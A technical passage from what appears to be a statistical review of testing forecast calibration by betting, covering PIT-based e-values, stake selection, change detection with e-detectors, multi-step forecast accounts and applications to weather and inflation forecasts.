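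Many of the corrected forecasts failed too. On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than forecast, and the sceptic's wealth rose in the first half of each year but not in the second. Separate density estimates for each half-year confirmed that the bias occurred only from January to June. The timing of the gains therefore helped identify a specific flaw to fix in the correction, which used one set of parameters for April to September and another for October to March and so could not capture this pattern.

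The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin, in northern Germany, are the most instructive case. They were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at about the end of 2011, so the errors nearly cancelled and the PIT histogram for the whole period looks almost flat. The sceptic's wealth stood above $10^7$ at the end of 2011. Because she had fitted her density to all the earlier data, she kept betting on the old bias, and her losses in 2012 and 2013 left her final wealth close to zero.

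Her rejection still stands, because the null hypothesis covers every day of the record. Under that hypothesis, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $10^7$ is at most $10^{-7}$, whatever the wealth does afterwards. The evidence remains strong after correcting for the choice of Schwerin as a striking case among 198 series (22 stations, three variables and three horizons), since 198 times $10^{-7}$ is only 0.00002. The later losses came from a second fault in the opposite direction, not from an improvement in the forecasts.

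Final wealth is still a reasonable summary in most cases. Across the stations, its rank correlation with the distance between the PIT histogram and a flat one ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, depending on the variable and the horizon. Grob and colleagues applied the same software to their inflation forecasts, using PITs for the normal distributions and ranks for an ensemble of recent inflation rates.

### Wrong forecasts with a uniform PIT

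The forecaster who tosses a coin each day and mixes the correct distribution with a shifted copy of it is known as the unfocused forecaster. Her PITs are exactly uniform, and the proof is short. Let $x$ be the change in the quantity since the previous day, which is standard normal with distribution function $\Phi$. After "up", she states the distribution function

$$G(x)=\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)\big),$$

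and after "down" she states $\tfrac12(\Phi(x)+\Phi(x+1))$, which is $G(x+1)$. Choose any $u$ between 0 and 1, and let $s$ be the point where $G(s)=u$. After "up", the PIT is at most $u$ if $x\le s$, and after "down" if $x\le s-1$. The coin has no influence on $x$, so the overall probability is

$$\tfrac12\Phi(s)+\tfrac12\Phi(s-1)=G(s)=u.$$

Because she tosses a new coin every day, the PITs are also independent. Every bet on them therefore has an expected factor of 1, whatever the sceptic learns from the past.

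However, the sceptic can see more than the PITs. If the forecast's mean is above yesterday's value, the coin must have landed on "up", and the outcome falls below the forecast's median with probability 0.69. A sceptic who makes this comparison before choosing her density can reach a growth rate of about 0.111, which brings her e-value to 20 in about 27 days. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) had warned that unreliable ensembles can likewise produce a flat rank histogram.

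The unfocused forecaster lacks a stronger property called autocalibration. A forecast is autocalibrated if the outcome, given the forecast, has exactly the stated distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show that autocalibration implies a uniform PIT, and that the converse fails even with a further check. That check, marginal calibration, compares the average forecast with the overall frequencies of the outcomes. It would expose the unfocused forecaster, whose average distribution for the daily change has variance 1.5 instead of 1. But take an outcome that falls into one of three intervals of equal length, and a forecaster who issues one of these three forecasts at random, spreading each probability evenly over its interval:

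| Stated probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Every forecast is wrong, but each interval has an average probability of one third in both columns, and the probability integral transform (PIT) falls into each quarter of (0,1) with probability exactly 0.25. A sceptic who sees each forecast before betting needs only about 23 rounds to reach an e-value of 20.

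A sequence of forecasts is autocalibrated if each forecast is the distribution of its outcome given the earlier outcomes, the earlier forecasts and the current forecast. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* shows that this holds exactly when each PIT is uniform and independent of all that information. The test of Arnold and colleagues checks independence only from the earlier PITs. To test autocalibration, the sceptic can let her density depend on the current forecast and on past outcomes, which she knows before she bets. She then has much more to learn, so she needs more data.

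For yes-or-no events the two notions coincide. Suppose a forecaster uses finitely many probabilities, and it rains with frequency $\pi$ on the days when she says $p$. On those days the density of the PIT is $(1-\pi)/(1-p)$ below the point $1-p$ and $\pi/p$ above it. No other stated probability causes a jump at that point, so the overall density can be flat only if the two values are equal, which means $\pi=p$.

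They also coincide for one-step forecasts that use only past outcomes. Gneiting and Resin prove that the PITs of such forecasts are independent and uniform if and only if every forecast is the true conditional distribution given the past outcomes. The argument is by induction over time. The first forecast uses no data, so it is a fixed distribution, and its PIT can be uniform only if the forecast is correct. Once the earlier forecasts are correct, the earlier PITs determine the earlier outcomes. The next PIT is independent of the earlier PITs and hence of the earlier outcomes. Given those outcomes, the next forecast is again a fixed distribution, so it must be correct too.

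An autoregression that predicts inflation from past inflation alone meets this condition, so a PIT test can in principle find any fault in it. Weather forecasts do not meet it, because they also draw on numerical models. The unfocused forecaster does not meet it either, because her forecasts depend on a coin toss, which is not a function of past outcomes. The equivalence fails even though the coin contains no information about the outcome.

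## Choosing the bets, and how soon miscalibration is found

Any bet that the sceptic fixes before the outcome is valid, even a poor one, so the error guarantee does not help her choose among bets. Whether she detects miscalibration after 50 forecasts, after 5,000 or never depends on her stakes.

### The growth rate and the best stake

Let $D$ be the quantity she bets on, such as $y-p$ for a rain forecast, so that $D$ has mean zero if the forecast is right. With stake $\lambda$ her factor is $1+\lambda D$, and her growth rate is

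$$g(\lambda)=\mathbb E[\log(1+\lambda D)],$$

where the expectation uses the true distribution. If the rounds are independent and alike, the law of large numbers makes her log wealth after $t$ rounds close to $t\,g(\lambda)$.

The function $g$ is zero at $\lambda=0$, has slope $\mathbb E[D]$ there, and is concave because the logarithm is. So if $\mathbb E[D]\ne0$, a small enough stake of the right sign always makes money in the long run. The best stake solves $\mathbb E[D/(1+\lambda D)]=0$, unless it lies at the limit of what she may stake. For small stakes we can use $\log(1+x)\approx x-x^2/2$, which gives

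$$\lambda^*\approx\frac{\mathbb E[D]}{\mathbb E[D^2]},\qquad g(\lambda^*)\approx\frac{\mathbb E[D]^2}{2\,\mathbb E[D^2]}.$$

A bias half as large therefore takes about four times as long to find. By the same approximation, a stake of $c$ times the best one gives $c(2-c)$ times the best growth rate. Half the best stake gives three quarters of the best growth rate, and twice the best stake gives zero growth.

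Suppose a forecaster says 50% every day and the event happens on 60% of days. The best stake is 0.4, which makes each day's e-value the likelihood ratio of 60% against 50%.

| Stake | Factor if it happens / if not | Growth rate | Expected wealth after 100 days | Wealth if 60 of 100 days have the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 0.0150 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.0201 | 51 | 7.5 |
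| 0.6 | 1.3 / 0.7 | 0.0147 | 339 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 / 0.6 | −0.0024 | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 2 / 0 | −∞ | 83 million | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky records. At a stake of 2, the sceptic loses everything on the first day without the event. The last column shows the result for a typical record, which is highest at the stake that maximises expected log wealth. Gamblers and investors call this way of choosing the stake the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

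The best growth rate also limits how quickly anyone can reject. Whatever stake the sceptic chooses, her log wealth grows by at most $g(\lambda^*)$ per round in expectation. It must reach $\log(1/\alpha)$ for her to reject, so she needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/g(\lambda^*)$ rounds on average, which is 149 days in the example. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan prove this bound in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) for every predictable betting strategy of this kind when the rounds are independent and identically distributed. They also show that a sceptic who has to learn her stake can match the bound asymptotically as $\alpha$ tends to 0.

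### Learning the stake from past outcomes

The sceptic doesn't know the true distribution, so Casgrain and colleagues replace it with the outcomes so far, each with equal weight. Maximising the growth rate then means choosing

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\arg\max_\lambda\ \sum_{i=1}^t\log(1+\lambda D_i),$$

the constant stake that would have made her richest up to now. This strategy is known as follow the leader in online convex optimisation, the study of repeated decisions whose losses are convex functions.

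After one day with the event, the stake that would have earned the most is 2, the largest allowed, so early on she needs a safeguard that keeps her stakes strictly inside the limits.

A strategy's regret is the log wealth of the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, minus the log wealth that the strategy actually earned. Bounds on regret hold for every sequence of outcomes, so they need no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Casgrain and colleagues use three strategies with known bounds:

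| Strategy | Next stake | Conditions | Regret after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | Best constant stake so far | Bounded slopes, strong concavity | Order $\log T$ |
| Follow the regularised leader | Best constant stake so far, after a penalty for distance from a reference stake | Bounded slopes, bounded range of stakes | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Online gradient descent | Current stake moved a little in the direction that would have paid in the last round | Bounded slopes, bounded range of stakes | Order $\sqrt T$ |

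The slope here is the derivative of one round's log factor with respect to the stake, $D/(1+\lambda D)$, which is bounded if the stakes stay away from their limits. Strong concavity requires the second derivative, $-D^2/(1+\lambda D)^2$, to stay away from zero. A quantile forecast meets this condition because $D$ takes only the values $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$. A forecast of the mean of a continuous outcome does not, because the outcome can be arbitrarily close to the forecast, which makes $D$ arbitrarily close to zero. Follow the leader may still work well in that case, but the $\log T$ bound no longer applies.

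The online Newton step is another common choice. It adapts its step size to the slopes seen so far and achieves regret of order $\log T$ without strong concavity. But the usual version keeps the stake between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and its regret bound covers only constant stakes within a restricted range. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that it cannot adapt if the best stake lies outside that range. In the earlier example of a 90% quantile that covers only 80% of outcomes, the best stake is $-1.11$. A sceptic who may stake at most $\tfrac12$ in either direction needs about 90 forecasts to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 67 at the best stake. When a forecaster gives 40% to events that happen 90% of the time, the cap cuts the growth rate from 0.55 to 0.21.

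Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend strategies whose regret is small relative to every allowed stake, such as Thomas Cover's universal portfolio. The sceptic divides her money among all constant stakes at the start and leaves each share to grow or shrink. In the version they use, her regret after $n$ rounds is at most $\tfrac12\log(n+1)+\log2$. For yes-or-no events with a constant forecast, the rule amounts to betting on the past frequency, with half an event and one observation added to the counts. Henzi and colleagues apply the same correction to their isotonic curve.

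Even logarithmic regret matters when the sceptic needs only $\log 20\approx3$ units of log wealth, because the regret bound reaches 3.0 after 100 rounds. For the 90% quantile that covers 80%, the regret bound guarantees an expected log wealth of $\log 20$ only after about 140 forecasts, twice as many as she needs if she knows the best stake. The match with the lower bound appears only for very small $\alpha$, where the regret from learning the stake is a small part of the total.

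### When rejection is certain

Casgrain and colleagues prove that the sceptic will eventually reject if two conditions hold. Her regret must be sublinear, meaning that regret divided by $T$ tends to zero. And there must be at least one constant stake $\lambda'$ in her range whose log wealth $\log L_T$ grows at least in proportion to time:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log L_T(\lambda')>0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

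The proof takes one line. By the definition of regret,

$$\frac1T\log W_T\ \ge\ \frac1T\log L_T(\lambda')-\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The last term vanishes and the one before it stays above some positive number. So even if the sceptic doesn't know $\lambda'$, her wealth grows exponentially and passes $1/\alpha$ with probability one, however small $\alpha$ is.

A test can fail at the second condition. Casgrain and colleagues verify it for stationary and ergodic data, which roughly means that the statistical behaviour of the outcomes does not drift and long-run averages settle down. For such data, the condition holds if some constant stake has a positive growth rate, which is true of an identification bet whenever $\mathbb E[D]\ne0$. Their further claim that, with exponential factors, the condition holds for every stationary and ergodic departure from the null is too strong. Suppose that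 each outcome is half the previous outcome plus independent noise with mean zero, and that a forecaster always states a mean of zero. The right forecast is half the previous outcome, so nearly every forecast is wrong. But the errors average zero in the long run, so every constant stake other than zero loses money. The sceptic can catch this forecaster only if her stake depends on something she observes, here the previous outcome.

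The theorem also gives no bound on how long rejection takes, and the simulations of Casgrain and colleagues do little to fill the gap. Each of their three examples runs follow the leader on a single simulated record:

- The outcomes come from a beta distribution with mean 0.29 and standard deviation 0.16, and the null hypothesis puts both at 0.4.
- For the same distribution, the null hypothesis puts the 5% quantile at 0.2 and the expected shortfall at 0.1, although the true values are about 0.06 and 0.04.
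- In a time series where each value is 0.5 times the previous one plus noise, the null hypothesis puts the coefficient at 0.65.

Each example uses only one record, so these runs illustrate the method but do not show how often the test rejects or how it compares with other tests. The first two null hypotheses are also far from the truth. The third is close to it, and even with the best constant stake, rejecting it would take several hundred observations on average.

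### A comparison of betting procedures

Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, prove upper bounds on the expected time to rejection when testing whether a bounded outcome, possibly with several components, has conditional mean zero. They argue that this setting covers forecasts of any functional with a bounded identification function. Unlike Casgrain and colleagues, they allow the miscalibration to fade over time, as it might if a forecaster slowly corrects her model.

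They compare two kinds of factor. One is the exponential factor $\exp(\lambda D-\lambda^2r^2/8)$, where $r$ is the width of the range of $D$, with a stake from follow the leader. The other is the linear factor $1+\lambda D$, with the stake capped at half its safe limit and chosen in one of three ways:

- Exponential weighting splits the money between the largest positive and the largest negative stake on each component, and leaves it there.
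- The online Newton step adjusts the stakes on all components together.
- A two-step method first learns which combination of components to bet on, then how much to stake on it.

The main theoretical difference is that the linear factor grows faster when the variance is small, while the exponential factor is always set for the largest variance that the range permits. Suppose that a forecaster puts the mean of an outcome between 0 and 1 at 0.50, but the true mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With its best stake, the exponential factor has a growth rate of 0.005 per round, so the e-value takes about 600 rounds to reach 20. With the linear factor, it takes about 68 rounds at a stake of 1, the cap that Durand and Wintenberger use, and about 39 at a stake just under the limit of 2.

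The same difference determines how quickly a fault can shrink and still be detected. If the average fault over the first $n$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the exponential factor never rejects in some cases. The corresponding limit for the linear factor is $1/n$, though the proof that it can get close to this limit requires the variance to shrink as well.

The simulations use $\alpha=0.05$, at most 1,000 rounds and 500 repetitions. In the first experiment the fault affects one component, and both the fault and the noise fade. The exponential factor rejected only when the fault faded more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$, as the theory predicts. The linear bets also rejected in cases where the theory gives no guarantee, so the bounds are far from sharp. In the second experiment the direction of the fault rotates once every 100 rounds while its size shrinks. Only the online Newton step still rejected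 when the fault shrank fast, but it took 330 milliseconds per round to compute, compared with less than 0.1 for the others.

A third experiment compares two probability forecasters by their Brier scores. An earlier method, which needs a guess at the true probability, was fastest when the guess was right but lost all its power when the guess lay at least halfway towards the worse forecaster's probability. Exponential weighting and the online Newton step need no guess and performed about as well as an average over several guesses.

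Durand and Wintenberger find that none of the three ways of choosing the linear stake is best overall. For a single forecast of a mean or a quantile, the dimension does not matter, and exponential weighting combines two betting strategies, one for each direction, each with a fixed stake. In this case, the choice of factor matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Deadlines and improving statistics

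Maximising the growth rate is the right aim for a long evaluation, but many evaluations end on a fixed date. Suppose the sceptic holds 12 units with one day left, in the example where the forecaster says 50% and the truth is 60%. The growth-optimal stake of 0.4 can bring her to at most 14.4. A stake of 1.34 takes her past 20 with probability 0.6 and is just as valid. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) develops stakes for tests of bounded means that must end by a known round. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) replaces the growth rate with an expected reward that depends on the time of rejection.

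The sceptic faces another problem when she learns the statistic as well as the stake, for example by fitting a density to past PIT values. Her early payoffs came from poor fits, so their average understates what the current fit can earn. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) proposes estimating the growth rate from the current statistic instead, and betting less when that estimate is uncertain. The resulting tests had more power than those using earlier betting strategies on various real and synthetic problems. However, the method is for independent data, and forecast errors are often dependent.

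### A forecaster who fails late

All these strategies have trouble with a forecaster who is calibrated for a long time and then fails. Suppose the 50% forecast is correct for 500 days before the frequency rises to 60%. A sceptic who stakes 0.4 throughout has a growth rate of $\tfrac12\log(1.2\times0.8)\approx-0.0204$ over those 500 days and enters day 501 with about 0.00004 units. She then needs about 656 more days to reach 20, instead of the 149 she would need if she started that day with 1 unit.

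A sceptic who learns her stake loses much less, because her stake shrinks towards zero while the forecasts are right. But after the change, 500 days of old data keep the stake too small. With the universal portfolio she needs about 610 days to detect the fault, instead of about 300 if it had been there from the start. The sceptic at Schwerin had a worse version of this problem because the old data kept her betting in the wrong direction.

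She may forget old data, for example by estimating the stake from only the last 100 days. The stake is still predictable, so the guarantee is unaffected. But estimates from 100 days are noisy, and betting on noise costs money for as long as the forecaster is calibrated. Forgetting also does not recover money already lost.

The sceptic can limit her losses by mixing in a stake of zero. If she holds back half her money in every round, her factor $E$ becomes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12E$, which is still an e-value, so the guarantee still holds. In the example, she then stakes 0.2 instead of 0.4. Her losses in the good period fall by about three quarters and her later growth rate by only a quarter, so she rejects 366 days after the change instead of 656. The reserve of $1/t$ that Arnold and colleagues use has little effect here, because it is almost zero by day 500.

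The evaluator can also save money for later starts. She divides her initial unit into shares and opens a new account with one share each day, and each account ignores everything before it opened. The total is a test supermartingale because the shares add up to at most 1. With 1,000 equal shares, the account that opens when the fault begins must grow 20,000-fold on its own to bring the total to 20, which takes about 492 days. In practice it takes less, because neighbouring accounts grow too. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that keeping the error probability at $\alpha$ this way typically makes the delay grow with the logarithm of the time of the change. With fewer accounts, each needs to grow less. If she opens one each January for ten years, each must grow 200-fold, which adds about 114 days to the original 149, though for a fault that begins in February she may have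 to wait for the next account.

Shin and colleagues' own proposal gives the sceptic a fresh unit of money every day. Their e-SR procedure, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, adds up the wealth of all the accounts, and their e-CUSUM procedure takes the largest. With $E_t$ as the factor for round $t$ and $M_0=0$, the updates are

$$M_t^{\text{SR}}=E_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}}+1),\qquad M_t^{\text{CU}}=E_t\,\max(M_{t-1}^{\text{CU}},1).$$

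The second formula describes a sceptic who restarts with one unit whenever her wealth has fallen below 1. Both processes are e-detectors, meaning that if the forecasts stay calibrated, the expected value of $M$ at any stopping time is at most the expected number of rounds up to that time. This holds because no bet makes money on average, so the sceptic cannot expect to hold more than she has received.

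Suppose she raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. She then holds at least $1/\alpha$ units, so the expected number of days before a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$. This guarantee on the average time to a false alarm, the average run length, is much weaker than Ville's inequality because it allows a false alarm to be certain eventually. For example, a sceptic who uses e-SR without betting holds $t$ units on day $t$ and raises an alarm on day $1/\alpha$. The familiar $\alpha=0.05$ would allow a false alarm every 20 days on average, so daily monitoring calls for a threshold nearer 1,000.

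The table shows the number of days until expected log wealth reaches the threshold for each procedure in the example. The last two rows are based only on the account that opens when the fault begins.

| Procedure | Guarantee if forecasts stay calibrated | Fault from day 1 | Fault after 500 good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake 0.4 | At most 5% chance of any false alarm | 149 | 656 |
| Stake 0.4, half the money held back | Same | 199 | 366 |
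| Universal portfolio | Same | about 300 | about 610 |
| 1,000 accounts sharing one unit | Same | at most 492 | at most 492 |
| e-SR with threshold 1,000 | False alarm after 1,000 days or more on average | at most 343 | at most 343 |

An evaluator who must defend a claim that a forecaster was miscalibrated needs the first kind of guarantee. Someone who runs a forecasting system and can tolerate an occasional unnecessary inspection will usually prefer e-SR.

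For the same threshold, e-SR always raises the alarm at least as early as e-CUSUM, because a sum of non-negative amounts is at least as large as its largest term. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend e-SR unless the evaluator can work out a lower threshold for e-CUSUM, which requires knowing how the factors behave before the change. This is usually hard to know, but for PIT bets the evaluator can simulate the whole procedure under the null hypothesis, because the PITs of ideal one-step forecasts are independent and uniform.

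Shin and colleagues illustrate e-detectors with basketball results. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' point differences from 2010 to 2018, looking for a rise in the average from at most −1 to above 1. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which corresponds to more than ten regular seasons between false alarms, the procedure detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

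An e-detector for calibration compares the forecasts with perfect calibration, so it will also raise an alarm over a small bias present from the first day. Some evaluators have accepted such a bias and want to know only whether it has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses problems of this type, where the same distributions are possible before and after the change. Its method runs an e-process against each distribution that could have produced the whole record, combines restarts for each, and takes the smallest result, so the alarm sounds only when no single distribution can account for all the data.

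## Forecasts made several steps ahead

All the tests so far multiply one factor per round, which works because each outcome arrives before the sceptic places her next bet. This is no longer true when, for example, a central bank forecasts inflation a year ahead every month. A forecast issued at time $t$ with horizon $h$ concerns the outcome at time $t+h$, and when the sceptic bets on it, $h-1$ of her earlier bets are still open.

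Suppose that weather comes in two-day blocks, and an unpredictable toss of a fair coin decides whether both days of a block are wet or both are dry. A weather service forecasts two days ahead, so it issues the forecasts for both days before the block begins. It gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and no forecaster could do better. A sceptic who stakes everything on rain every day gets a daily factor of 2 or 0, which is fair given what she knew when the service issued the forecast. But if she starts with wealth 1 and multiplies the factors, her wealth after one block is 4 or 0, with mean 2. If the first three blocks are wet, which has probability 1/8, her wealth reaches 32 on the fifth day. In a valid test, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5% when the forecasts are calibrated.

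By the evening of the first day she knows whether the second day will be wet, and therefore whether the second factor will be 2 or 0. Multiplying the factors means betting the first day's winnings on the second day at odds set before the block began, when she did not yet have those winnings.

Arnold and colleagues therefore define sequential e-values at lag $h$ by the condition

$$\mathbb E[E_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-h}]\le1,$$

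where $\mathcal F_{t-h}$ is the information available when the forecaster issued the forecast for time $t$. The condition leaves open how factors less than $h$ rounds apart depend on each other. Even an ideal forecaster has dependent PITs at longer horizons. Annual inflation in May and annual inflation in June, for example, share eleven monthly price changes, so a surprise in one usually appears in the other.

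### One account for each step

The sceptic can avoid the problem by opening $h$ accounts and using them in turn. At $h=12$ with monthly forecasts, one account bets only on Januaries, another only on Februaries, and so on. Each account knows the result of its last bet before it places the next, so it can reinvest its winnings. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, proposed this scheme for comparing two forecasters, and Arnold and colleagues use it for calibration. At time $T$ the sceptic reports the average of the accounts,

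$$e_T=\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^h\ \prod_{l\in I_k(T)}E_l,$$

where $I_k(T)$ contains the times $k,k+h,k+2h,\dots$ up to $T$. Each product has an expected value of at most 1, so the average is an e-value at any time $T$ fixed in advance.

But the average is not an e-process. In the two-day example the sceptic has two accounts, one for the first day of each block and one for the second, and each stakes everything on rain. If the first day is dry, the first account holds 0. The second still holds 1 because its bet is open, but she already knows it will lose, so she stops and reports the average, 0.5. If the first day is wet, she waits until the second day, when both accounts hold 2, and reports 2. Her expected report is $\tfrac12\times0.5+\tfrac12\times2=1.25$, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-process.

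Henzi and Ziegel explain the difficulty by noting that a sceptic who stops at time $\tau$ can refuse new bets but cannot cancel the $h-1$ she has already placed. If she waits for them to settle, the guarantee holds, because $\mathbb E[e_{\tau+h-1}]\le1$ for every stopping time $\tau$. In the example, she would then report 0 after a dry first day, and her expected report would be 1.

### Rejecting without waiting

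A sceptic who wants to reject as soon as the evidence is strong enough can use the running maximum of each account. Ville's inequality holds for every account on its own, so one over its running maximum is a p-value. There are $h$ such p-values, with unknown dependence between them. Arnold and colleagues combine them using a result of Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang, by which the harmonic mean of $h$ p-values, multiplied by $e\log h$, is again a p-value (here $e$ is Euler's number). The sceptic therefore rejects when

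$$\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^h\max_{s\le t}M^{[k]}_s\ \ge\ \frac{e\log h}{\alpha},$$

where $M^{[k]}_s$ is the wealth of account $k$ at time $s$.

| Horizon $h$ | $e\log h$ | Average of maxima needed at $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 60 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 97 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 135 |

Arnold and colleagues state the rule for every $h>1$, but its constant is slightly too small at $h=2$, where $e\log2\approx1.88$. Let $p_1$ be uniform on (0,1), and let $p_2=c-p_1$ if $p_1\le c$ and $p_2=p_1$ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, and with probability $c$ the average of $1/p_1$ and $1/p_2$ is at least $2/c$. At $\alpha=0.05$, taking $c\approx0.053$ makes this average reach the threshold $1.88/\alpha$, so the combined test can reject with probability 5.3%. The right constant is 2, which raises the threshold from 37.7 to 40. It is sufficient because the average can reach $2/\alpha$ only if at least one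 account does, and each does so with probability at most $\alpha/2$. The original constant is large enough for three or more steps.

Henzi and Ziegel use a different rule, based on how much the open bets can still lose. Once the sceptic stops placing new bets, each account has at most one open bet. If $m$ is the smallest possible payoff of any open bet, the average will be at least $m\,e_t$ when all of them have settled. So if $e_t\ge1/(\alpha m)$, the final average is certain to reach $1/\alpha$, and she may reject at once.

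The threshold depends only on the bets, not on the horizon. For the 90% quantile that covers 80% of outcomes, the best bet pays 0.889 on a hit and 2 on a miss, so $m=0.889$ and the threshold is 22.5, even at $h=12$. A beta density that bets on outcomes above the forecast pays almost nothing on very low outcomes, so $m$ is 0 and the sceptic cannot reject while such a bet is open. Arnold and colleagues call the method potentially very conservative for this reason. If the sceptic holds back a third of the money in every round, $m$ is at least 1/3 and the threshold is at most 60 at any horizon, while her growth rate falls by only about a ninth for small stakes. She can also multiply each account by the smallest payoff of its own open bet before averaging, which is never worse than multiplying every account by the smallest payoff among all open bets.

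The damped process $m\,e_t$ is an e-process. Grob and colleagues describe it as a test supermartingale, but a supermartingale cannot grow in expectation, and this process can. In the two-day example, it is 0 while an open bet could lose everything, and its expected value is 1 after that bet has settled. The test is valid either way.

Most of the delay comes from dividing the forecasts among twelve accounts, not from the higher thresholds. In the quantile example, a sceptic betting one step ahead needed about 67 forecasts. At $h=12$, each account gets only every twelfth forecast. At the same growth rate, it takes roughly 840 forecasts for every account to reach 22.5 and roughly 1,330 for every account to reach 135. These figures overstate the wait somewhat, because unusually large gains in one account can be enough to raise the average to the threshold. In simulated comparisons of forecasters,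 Henzi and Ziegel found that their test lost more power at two and three steps than the classical test did.

### Evidence gathered with less information

The average of the accounts fails as an e-process because the person who decides when to stop has more information than any single account uses. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024; accepted by the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2026) treats this problem in general. A filtration is a record of what an observer knows at each time, and it is coarser than another if its observer always knows the same or less. An e-process in a coarser filtration is valid only at stopping times that its observer could have used.

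Choe and Ramdas's main example is a test of whether a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, such as days of high volatility on a stock market, is independent and identically distributed. One standard method is to convert the outcomes into randomised ranks and bet on those. They simulated independent outcomes with probability 0.3 and stopped at the first run of five zeros, which an observer of the ranks alone could not recognise. Over 10,000 simulations, the mean wealth at the stop was 1.39, though the null hypothesis was true. For a different e-process, built from the outcomes themselves, the mean was 0.25.

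P-values do not have this problem. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$, so it makes no difference what the person who stops the test knows. One over the running maximum is therefore a valid p-value for every observer, and the sceptic can convert it back into an e-value. She applies an increasing function $A$, called an adjuster, to the running maximum $w$ of the wealth. The function must satisfy

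$$\int_1^\infty\frac{A(w)}{w^2}\,dw\le1.$$

The condition comes from Ville's inequality. The running maximum exceeds $w$ with probability at most $1/w$, and in the worst case, where equality holds, its density is $1/w^2$. The integral is then the expected value of the adjusted maximum. One example is $A(w)=\sqrt w-1$. By default, Choe and Ramdas use

$$A(w)=\frac{w-1-\log w}{(\log w)^2},$$

which turns a peak of 20 into an e-value of 1.8, and a peak of 1,000 into 21. They also prove that, in a formal sense, adjusters are necessary for carrying arbitrary e-processes into a finer filtration.

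To test multi-step forecasts, the sceptic can adjust the running maximum of each account and average the results. This adjusted average is an e-process for someone who sees everything, so she may stop at any time and report its value. But if all accounts grow equally, each must reach about 950 before the adjusted average reaches 20, whereas the $e\log h$ rule at twelve steps requires only 135. The $e\log h$ rule is therefore better for a single decision at the 5% level. The adjusted average is useful if she wants an e-value to combine with other evidence later. For instance, she can average it with an e-process that needs no adjustment because it is already valid in the finer filtration.

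An adjusted maximum also never falls. The sceptic who bet against the wind forecasts for Schwerin lost nearly all her wealth after it peaked above $10^7$, but with an adjusted maximum she could still have reported an e-value of about 38,000 at the end.

### Inflation forecasts for three economies

Grob and colleagues (August 2026) applied the separate accounts and the $e\log h$ rule to forecasts of annual consumer price inflation, made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They fitted each model to the first 40% of the data for each economy and then re-estimated it every month. This left 470 one-month forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the Euro Area from 2010, all ending in April 2025.

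Three of the nine models are simple: a normal distribution around the latest inflation rate (the no-change forecast), a normal distribution around the mean of the last 20 months, and an ensemble made of the last 20 values. A fourth, ARIMA(1,1,0), predicts the next change in inflation from the previous change. The others are three Bayesian vector autoregressions with different priors, a dynamic factor model (which summarises many economic series in a few common factors), and a random forest that predicts a whole distribution. The sceptic placed beta bets, or beta-binomial bets for the ensemble. The table shows the one-month results for six models. Each cell gives the p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample, followed by the highest wealth the sceptic reached.

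| Model | United States | Euro Area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.16; 1,870 | 0.66; 1,210 | 0.20; 2.1 |
| Mean of 20 months | 0.000; $2\times10^{34}$ | 0.15; $3\times10^7$ | 0.02; $3\times10^9$ |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 0.26; 18,200 | 0.52; 200 | 0.11; 1.4 |
| Vector autoregression (Normal–Wishart prior) | 0.31; $6\times10^{30}$ | 0.16; $5\times10^{29}$ | 0.97; 20,000 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.10; 97,000 | 0.82; $2\times10^7$ | 0.06; 1.4 |
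| Random forest | 0.000; $5\times10^{14}$ | 0.004; 113 | 0.000; $10^7$ |

The results of the two methods differ most for the vector autoregressions. Because these models' forecasts were overconfident, the sceptic made enormous profits in the United States in 2008–2009 and in the Euro Area in 2021–2022. Over the full sample, however, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reject uniformity of their one-month PITs in any of the three economies.

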